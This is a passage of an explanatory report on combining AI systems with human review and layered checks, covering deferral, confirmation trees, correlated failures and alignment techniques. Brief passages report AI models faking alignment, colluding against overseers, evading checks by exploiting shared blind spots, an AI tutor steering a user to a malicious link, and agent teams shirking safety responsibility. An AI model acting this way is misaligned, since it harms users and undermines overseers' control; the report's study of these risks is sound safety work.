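where q is the probability that the model gives to an option, and e is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 if not. The model therefore learns to put more weight on "defer" in the kinds of cases that the expert gets right. If the best diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has an 80% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, for the diagnosis and 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, for "defer", so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that whatever minimises this loss follows the best possible rule, although a real model with limited data will only approximate it.

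A simpler approach is to train the AI as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare that prediction with the AI's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the AI is a simple model. Suppose the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may do badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A hospital that buys a finished model can't train it this way, but it can still predict where its own doctors do better.

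Predicting people's errors as well as the algorithm's seems to be worthwhile. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), dividing cases by the algorithm's uncertainty alone gave better results than leaving every case to the algorithm or every case to people. Predicting both kinds of error gave larger gains.

The method needs many past decisions by the same reviewers, along with the correct answers, and these records go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses reviewers whose reliability changes over time. The records should also come from the conditions in which the reviewers will work. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it, so their accuracy when working alone is a poor predictor of how often they will correct the AI.

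### Where deferral worked

Some of the best evidence for deferral by confidence comes from a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of about five people per sentence.

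The combined system kept the AI's verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the people's vote on the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The doubtful sentences were harder for people too, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. (The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high.)

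Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Seeing its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate where it was right and less accurate where it was wrong, with no clear overall gain. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people with this evidence voted, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that rise, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised people, the system reached 90.3% when they had no help. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference to their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

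### Where it hardly helped

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the reviewers were 420 people without special expertise. The researchers left out one set, on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time. They used part of the rest to choose thresholds for deferral, then tested the results on 952 items.

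The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these items and a majority vote of people on 49.9%. The best combination was right on 69.3%, or about four more of the 952 items than the AI alone. That gain is far too small to rule out chance, and the study's estimated power to detect it was 5.4%.

Routing items to people could not have helped much, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect router would have reached only about 78% accuracy. People were also wrong on more than two thirds of the AI's errors. Judging from the published figures, when only one side was right, it was the AI about three times in four.

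Confidence couldn't pick out that 8.9%. On the three sets of transcripts about deception, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Across 191 low-confidence items from all eight sets, the best score reached an AUROC of 0.81, which is normally considered good, but a score that finds the AI's errors doesn't necessarily find the errors that people can correct. On the 122 low-confidence items in the test, people did no better than the AI, which was right 37.7% of the time. Individuals were right 28.4% of the time, and a vote of three people was right 35.2% of the time.

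Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with these items by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's. The gain was 17.4 points on items where the AI's own answer was right and 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on items where it was wrong. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they were mostly copying its right answers. That makes people more accurate but adds nothing to a system that already has those answers. The suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for instance when they pointed to one passage in a long story.

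In another version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people for help with those it was unsure about. This helped with questions that require combining several facts, but every answer about deception was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the case into ten questions, all about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

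The two experiments agree better than their headline figures suggest. One of Xu and colleagues' sets consisted of factual questions that people could answer by searching the web, much like the fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Deferral raised accuracy on that set from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6 points, though this was only about three items. It changed nothing on most of the other sets. People can check a doubtful fact with a search engine, but a person without training in chemistry can do little with a doubtful question about organic synthesis. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) similarly argued that, with earlier systems, people have to disagree with the AI more often on low-confidence cases and be able to solve those cases themselves. Expert reviewers might have done much better than Xu and colleagues' participants, but a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would probably leave fewer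 errors to correct.

The kind of task may be a better guide than confidence. In one of the deception sets, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The AI noticed suspicious links that people missed. A router could use that difference, but Xu and colleagues found it by reading the results afterwards and haven't tested it on new cases.

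### The hybrid confirmation tree

A confidence threshold also misses every error that the AI makes confidently. One way to find such errors is to have a person judge the case without seeing the AI's answer, and look for disagreement. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version for decisions with two options. A person and an AI judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

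If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability m, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

The terms cover the three ways to succeed: the first person and the AI are both right, both people are right and outvote the AI, or the AI and the second person are right and outvote the first. With people at 80% and the AI at 90%, the terms are 72%, 6.4% and 14.4%, which add up to 92.8%. This beats the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, which is right 89.6% of the time. The tree needs 1.26 human judgements per case on average, while the vote needs 2.32 even if the third person judges only when the first two disagree.

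The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so the tree is more accurate than the AI only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. If two people are independent and each is right 80% of the time, they have a 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, chance of being right when they agree, so an AI with 95% accuracy would do better without them.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on human judgements from six earlier datasets, combining two people's judgements of each case with a machine's answer.

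| Task | Cases | Human judgements | Gain over a three-person vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 15,700 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 14,500 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 1,347 | 7.9 points |
| Whether a defendant will be rearrested | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.3 points |
| World events, from a forecasting competition | 52 | 1,055 | 10.4 points |
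| World events, from ForecastBench | 422 | 21,302 | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets. To beat both the vote and the machine, the tree needs people and a machine of similar accuracy whose errors are only weakly correlated. If the first person and the machine make the same mistake, the tree accepts their wrong answer without asking a second person. If the machine is right but both people make the same mistake, they overrule it. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the machine's, which gave the tree an advantage over a human vote but not over the machine.

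The tree can still be useful where a person must approve every decision. In such work, it is more common to show one person the AI's answer and let them decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by an average of 4.45 points, but it needed a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

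The reason is that people usually stick with their first judgement. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did better. They kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than a person with advice. It was still more accurate on average because the AI was right on 77% of cases. An organisation that worries mainly about a rare and severe AI error could therefore be worse off with the tree, even if average accuracy rises.

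The tree's advantage over AI advice depends heavily on how accurate the second person is. When the first person was in the least accurate third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the second person was in the most accurate third, but did slightly worse than AI advice if the second person was also in the least accurate third. A clinic could let junior doctors make the first judgement and save its best specialist for the disagreements.

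### Confidence or disagreement

Xu and colleagues' results and the confirmation tree both show that a person can improve on the AI's accuracy only where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and only if something identifies those cases. Confidence takes little effort to measure, but it didn't identify them on most of the tasks Xu and colleagues tried. Selecting the cases where the person and the AI disagree captures all of them, but it also captures every case in which the AI is right and the person is wrong, so another judgement is needed to tell them apart. If the second person, who makes that judgement, is much less accurate than the AI, they will often choose the wrong answer.

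Using disagreement also takes far more human work. If people are 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the tree would need 12,600 human judgements for 10,000 cases, compared with 2,000 in the threshold example. Using disagreement makes most sense where people already read every case, as in breast cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend two radiologists for each mammogram.

A developer can find out in advance how much either method could add. Reviewers judge a few hundred typical cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the developer measures the share of cases where only the reviewer is right. As with a pool of models, that share is the most that choosing between the answers can add to the AI's accuracy. If it is large enough to matter, the developer can check whether the AI's confidence was low on those cases. If so, a confidence threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the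 system needs another signal, such as the type of case or an independent human judgement.

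## How much protection do several mitigations give together?

Most applications use more than one mitigation, so a second may catch an error that the first misses. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. In practice they usually miss more, because errors that one check misses tend to be hard for the other to catch too. Adding a check can also make an existing one less effective.

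### The conditional miss rate

An error does harm only if every mitigation in its path misses it. With two mitigations, the chance of that is

(first one's miss rate) × (second one's miss rate on the errors that the first missed).

The second factor is the conditional miss rate. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors and the first check misses 100 of them. If the second check misses 10% of those 100, 10 errors remain, or 1% of the total. If it misses 40%, 40 remain, or 4% of the total. A third check multiplies the result by its miss rate on the errors that both earlier checks missed.

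A check's overall miss rate is a poor guide to its miss rate on errors that an earlier check missed. Suppose a team has two candidates for the second check. Check A catches 90% of all errors but only 20 of the 100 that the first check missed, so it would leave 80. Check B catches only 20% of all errors but 70 of those 100, so it would leave 30. The team has to run both candidates on errors that the first check missed to find this out.

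### Common causes

Nuclear engineers dealt with this problem early, because a reactor's backup systems are useless if one event disables them all. In their course slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guidance on modelling such failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

The simplest model has a single parameter, β. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, engineers attribute a share β of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components at once, such as vibration, contamination or poor maintenance. They treat the remaining failures as independent. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

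βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two pumps each fail one time in a thousand, and 10% of those failures come from causes that disable both pumps (a β of 10%), common causes alone disable both one time in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate expected if the pumps failed independently.

The same formula works for checks. If each check misses 10% of errors and β is 36%, two checks together miss about 4%. Adding more checks of the same kind can't lower that below βp, which is 3.6%, and a third check nearly reaches that limit.

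The model is crude because a common cause in it disables either all components or none. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists it alongside two models with more parameters, which can represent causes that disable only some components.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

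*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

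Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification that would explain these mistakes, and the shared faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities.

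Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while the average majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about once. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

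The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing. In their own later experiment, with six programs in six languages, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults.

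In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the critics had published no failure rates from that experiment, and that the critics' specification described the algorithms in detail, which left programmers less room to differ. The reply is one side's account, and the critics were right that one small problem can't settle the matter for all software (the original paper had made the same reservation). But the evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of whether programs fail independently. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence.

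Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could show that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need.

Extra versions used to be expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made them cheap, and people have started experimenting with the idea again. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models between them, write 48 versions of the interceptor program in three languages. They too found that many of the failures coincided. Still, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions can be usefully more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent.

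### Why separate work leads to the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the builders apart is not enough. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on case x. Two versions built in complete isolation both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, the chance that both fail is

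E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over cases and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between cases. The first term is what independence would predict. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in any realistic task the versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to people who check AI output. Suppose two reviewers look for errors in AI-written letters without seeing each other's work. Out of 1,000 errors, 750 are obvious and both reviewers always catch them. The other 250 are buried in dense tables, where each reviewer misses 40%. Each reviewer therefore misses 100 errors, or 10% of the total. Both miss 16% (40% × 40%) of the buried errors, which is 40 errors, or 4% of the total. In the formula, 0.1² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.03, which add up to 0.04.

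The reviewers shared no information with each other. But any error the first reviewer misses must be a buried one, and the second reviewer misses 40% of those.

A third such reviewer would reduce the 40 errors to 16, or 1.6%. In the beta-factor example, two checks also missed 4% between them, yet a third lowered that only to 3.6%. Measuring two checks together therefore can't show how much a third would add. (Pairwise error correlations have the same limitation for ensembles of models.)

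The gap between predicted and actual rates of joint failure can be much wider when failures are rare and concentrated in a few kinds of case. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, versions never fail on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use, but often fail on the rest. The average version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often.

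### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same cases hard. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption and considered two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that both fail is then

E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the methods were independent.

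Suppose a program replaces the second reviewer and compares each number in a letter with the hospital's database. It also misses 40% of the errors in some group of 250 and catches all the others. The result depends on which 250 they are:

| Overlap between the two hard groups | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The same 250 errors | 40 |
| About 62 errors in common, as chance would give | 10 |
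| No errors in common | 0 |

Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, a backup system should mix the available methods as evenly as possible. Other things are often unequal, though, and a method that fails on different cases can still be the worse choice if it fails much more often, as is true of models in an ensemble. Mixing methods can also make a two-out-of-three vote worse, because the vote fails whenever any two members fail. Littlewood and colleagues also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

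Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how many dangerous actions by AI agents got past pairs of checks. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions together missed 5.2%. One judge and a rule-based check together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The second judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the first had missed, while the rule-based check missed about an eighth.

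### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers of very capable AI systems also plan to rely on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether those layers would fail together. They looked at alignment techniques, which are methods of designing or training AI systems so that they don't cause harm, and in particular catastrophic harm. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate miss rates, so Dung and Mai compared the techniques by argument. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

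- Safety costs so much money or performance that companies won't pay for it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in their development to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other against the people overseeing them.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
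- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

For each technique and each condition, they judged whether the technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing. Their table gives these totals:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
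| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
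| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest and fit easily into current training, but the same five conditions could make any of them fail. A company that used all three could therefore lose all three layers of protection at once. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because they share only one such condition, the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same way as the others.

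The table is a useful list of possible failures, but it can't be used to calculate a conditional miss rate. A "non-negligible" chance of failure could be 2% or 90%, and two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different occasions. The totals also give every condition equal weight, although some are surely more likely than others. Some of the judgements are shaky too. For example, the table doesn't count faked good behaviour or collusion as risks for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

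### When somebody looks for the gap

An intelligent adversary can undermine all such calculations by seeking out weaknesses that the layers share. In the example of the two reviewers, a quarter of natural errors are in the dense tables. An adversary who knew that the reviewers were weaker there could put every error in those tables, and both reviewers would then miss 16% of the errors instead of 4%. If the adversary found a kind of error that neither reviewer ever notices, they would miss all of them, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not help.

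This objection is strong when people attack a system on purpose, or when a capable AI system might try to evade its overseers. Average miss rates, including Yang's, are then too optimistic because they come from a fixed set of cases. Ordinary errors aren't aimed at gaps in the protection, so a measured average remains a fair estimate of how often they are missed, as long as the mix of cases stays the same.

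### How one mitigation can weaken another

So far each mitigation has worked as well in company as alone. But people change their behaviour when they know that something else is also checking. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 documents wrong, and a reviewer working alone catches 60 of the errors, leaving 40. The organisation then adds an automatic check that removes half of the errors before the reviewer sees them. What happens next depends on the reviewer:

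| Reviewer's catch rate after the change | Errors left |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20 |
| 30% | 35 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 10% | 45 |

If the catch rate falls below 20%, the organisation is worse off than it was without the automatic check.

The catch rate could fall for two reasons. The automatic check removes the easy errors first, so the remaining ones are harder to spot. The reviewer may also relax, as people tend to do when errors become rare or a machine seems confident. The first effect only makes the new check less valuable than it looked, but the second can make the combination worse than it was without the check, because the reviewer may miss errors they would previously have caught.

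Adding components can also add faults. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower the reliability even of hardware, because there are more components to fail. An ensemble, for instance, needs a program to count the votes, and a bug in that program can produce a wrong answer even when every model is right.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If five automatic checks each wrongly flag 2% of right answers, independently of each other, together they flag 9.6% of them. When 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the checks flag about 95 right answers and at most 10 wrong ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false. People who investigate false alarms every day soon learn to dismiss all alarms, including the real ones.

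Using one mitigation can even rule out another. Littlewood and colleagues describe how Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777. Keeping the versions independent would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus chose separately written versions for its A320, A330 and A340 families.

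### Teams of AI agents and diffusion of responsibility

People in a group may each leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (November 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models.

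In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, so they had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

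Teams generally built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how the model behaves alone or from how a team did on another task.

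The records of the agents' work suggest why. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it, because it was outside the part of the job the manager had given them. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 24 points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points.

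That adjustment can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. Another language model judged what the agents had done, and it had access to the outcome of each run. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. In the sepsis task, review by separate reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

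Putting one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points compared with an ordinary team. Having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they tested no more than before. Doing both raised it by 32 points. In the news task, the combination brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for every model except one, whose team was still 8 points behind.

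These were choices between conflicting goals more than simple mistakes, and all the models came from one company, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems. The failure of review is still a warning for anyone who plans to add more checkers. Each agent could do its own part properly while none took responsibility for the result. Making one agent responsible for the result helped more than any form of review.

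### When an imperfect layer is still worth adding

A layer can still be useful if it isn't independent of the others. A second check that misses 40% of what the first missed still removes 60% of the remaining errors. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second program prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused on its own.

A fair assessment of a second layer compares it with spending the same money on improving the first, which often has diminishing returns. Testing tends to find the common faults first, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and each cause fewer failures. Littlewood and colleagues describe data from IBM systems in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Once mostly rare faults remain, even a mediocre second layer that works differently may prevent more failures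 than further work on the first.

A second layer also protects against a first layer that is worse than anyone realizes. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the rate that an engineer can promise with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This can happen if the good versions all share a few rare faults, while the additional faults of the bad versions differ from one version to the next. A hospital that can't tell whether its AI system is one of the good ones may care more about the rate it can be 99% confident of than about the average.

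The remaining drawback is that a new layer stops some right answers by mistake. Suppose 100 errors remain among 10,000 cases, and a new check catches 30 of them but stops 1% of the 9,900 right answers, or 99. Leaving aside its price, the check is worth adding only if a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a needless stop. A false diagnosis in a medical record easily does that much harm, but a bad film recommendation probably doesn't.

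## How far do general techniques carry over from one application to another?

A developer can add an ensemble, a confidence score or a review queue to almost any AI system, but the benefit varies so much between tasks that good results in one application are weak evidence of good results in another. In two large comparisons of general robustness methods, no method was best on every dataset, and the researchers saw no way to pick the best one in advance. The practice of testing candidate methods on cases from the intended application carries over much better.

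### The case for general techniques

The most general way to reduce errors is to use a better model. A developer who switches to a stronger one usually gets fewer errors in law, medicine and programming, without studying any of those fields. Such gains can also extend to unfamiliar conditions. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that image classifiers' accuracy on a standard test reliably predicted their accuracy on five other collections of pictures. No special robustness technique consistently raised accuracy above the predicted level. CLIP was the first model to do so, after learning from a very wide range of captioned pictures and with no extra training for the task.

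Voting and confidence methods can be used in any field because they don't depend on the subject. Even conformal prediction's guarantee holds in every field, as long as there is no distribution shift.

Shared methods also get more scrutiny. If thousands of organisations use the same confidence score, somebody will probably notice its faults, and a regulator can compare products that report the same measures. SCAI calls for tests that are standardised, reproducible and as close as possible to the tasks people will use the system for. These aims can conflict, because a test that closely fits one hospital is less useful for comparing products across hospitals.

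### The case for context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Suppose a scammer has a model write an email that urges the reader to click a link before a deadline. An honest project manager might send the same email. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse to write ordinary business emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences elsewhere, for instance in email scanners.

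The essay supports the case for context less than its title suggests, at least for ordinary errors. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They exclude cases where people rely on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and accept that studying the models makes sense there. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

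There are better reasons to think that ordinary errors depend on context. A wrong summary may be harmless when it is used to route a letter but dangerous in a medical record. Some outputs are also harder to review. Most people can check a doubtful fact with a search engine, but few can check a step in organic chemistry. The conditions of use matter too. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas safety work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at dangers that aren't specific to one application. Such work would not reveal, for example, that a car's cameras can't detect lane markings in snow.

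Some systems don't work at all for the job their owners give them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that critics and lawmakers too often assume AI products work. In one of its examples, Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

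"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on 283 reported failures between 2012 and 2021 to define four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appear after deployment, and communication failures, such as exaggerated claims by vendors. General techniques can't help with the impossible tasks. If a face contains no information about whether someone is a criminal, a vote among five models looking at photographs is still a guess, and a reviewer with the same photographs can't correct it.

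These cases come from a database of reported incidents, so they can't show how often AI fails. They also predate current language models, which can do many things that earlier systems couldn't. The taxonomy also offers some support for the view that general techniques carry over. Its four groups contain only ten types of failure, yet they cover policing, housing, medicine and schools, so one checklist may be useful in many fields. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces the taxonomy, adds that some faults of general-purpose AI may appear only in real use. If so, even an informative test of the model would not be enough to establish that a product works.

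### Robustness methods across many datasets

Image recognition is a good test of these arguments because researchers there have spent years on general methods for coping with distribution shift. In a field called domain generalisation, a model learns from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and then has to classify pictures from a source it has never seen, such as cartoons. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty training methods for this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training on seven datasets, using 45,900 trained neural networks. The table gives accuracy on unseen sources for ordinary training and four of the eight methods.

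| Method | Wildlife cameras in new places | Pictures in a new style (DomainNet) | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| MMD | 49.3% | 39.4% | 66.8% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |

CORAL and MMD train the network to represent pictures from different sources similarly. IRM looks for features that support the same classifier in every source, and Group DRO gives more weight to the sources with the largest errors. None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. MMD gained 2.1 points on the wildlife cameras but lost 1.8 on DomainNet.

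*WILDS* (2020) reached a similar result on ten datasets that reflect real applications, including tumour images from different hospitals. Accuracy dropped substantially when the test data differed from the training data, and existing methods did not close the gap.

A year later, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods on six datasets, training more than 85,000 models and controlling exactly what changed between training and testing. Suppose a model has to recognise shapes. If nearly all the circles in its training pictures are red, it may learn colour instead of shape. Or the training pictures may contain only a few red shapes, or none.

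Two simple techniques often gave large gains. Pretraining has the model learn first from a big general collection of pictures, and augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures. The two studies mostly agree, although this result looks more encouraging than the earlier one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had built both techniques into their ordinary training, so the special methods had a much stronger baseline to beat.

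The best method still changed from one dataset to another. When the test images came from conditions missing in training, pretraining did best on artificial images, but not on tissue images from a new hospital or wildlife camera images from new places. Randomly changing the colours was essential on two artificial datasets but harmful on the tissue images, presumably because the colour of a stained cell carries information. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can choose the best method from the dataset alone, and advised developers to use whatever they know about the expected shift.

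Researchers have since turned to foundation models, which are large models with very broad initial training. According to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), these models already do well on benchmarks like DomainNet without special training. This is a success for the general approach, but three studies from 2026 show its limits in medical imaging.

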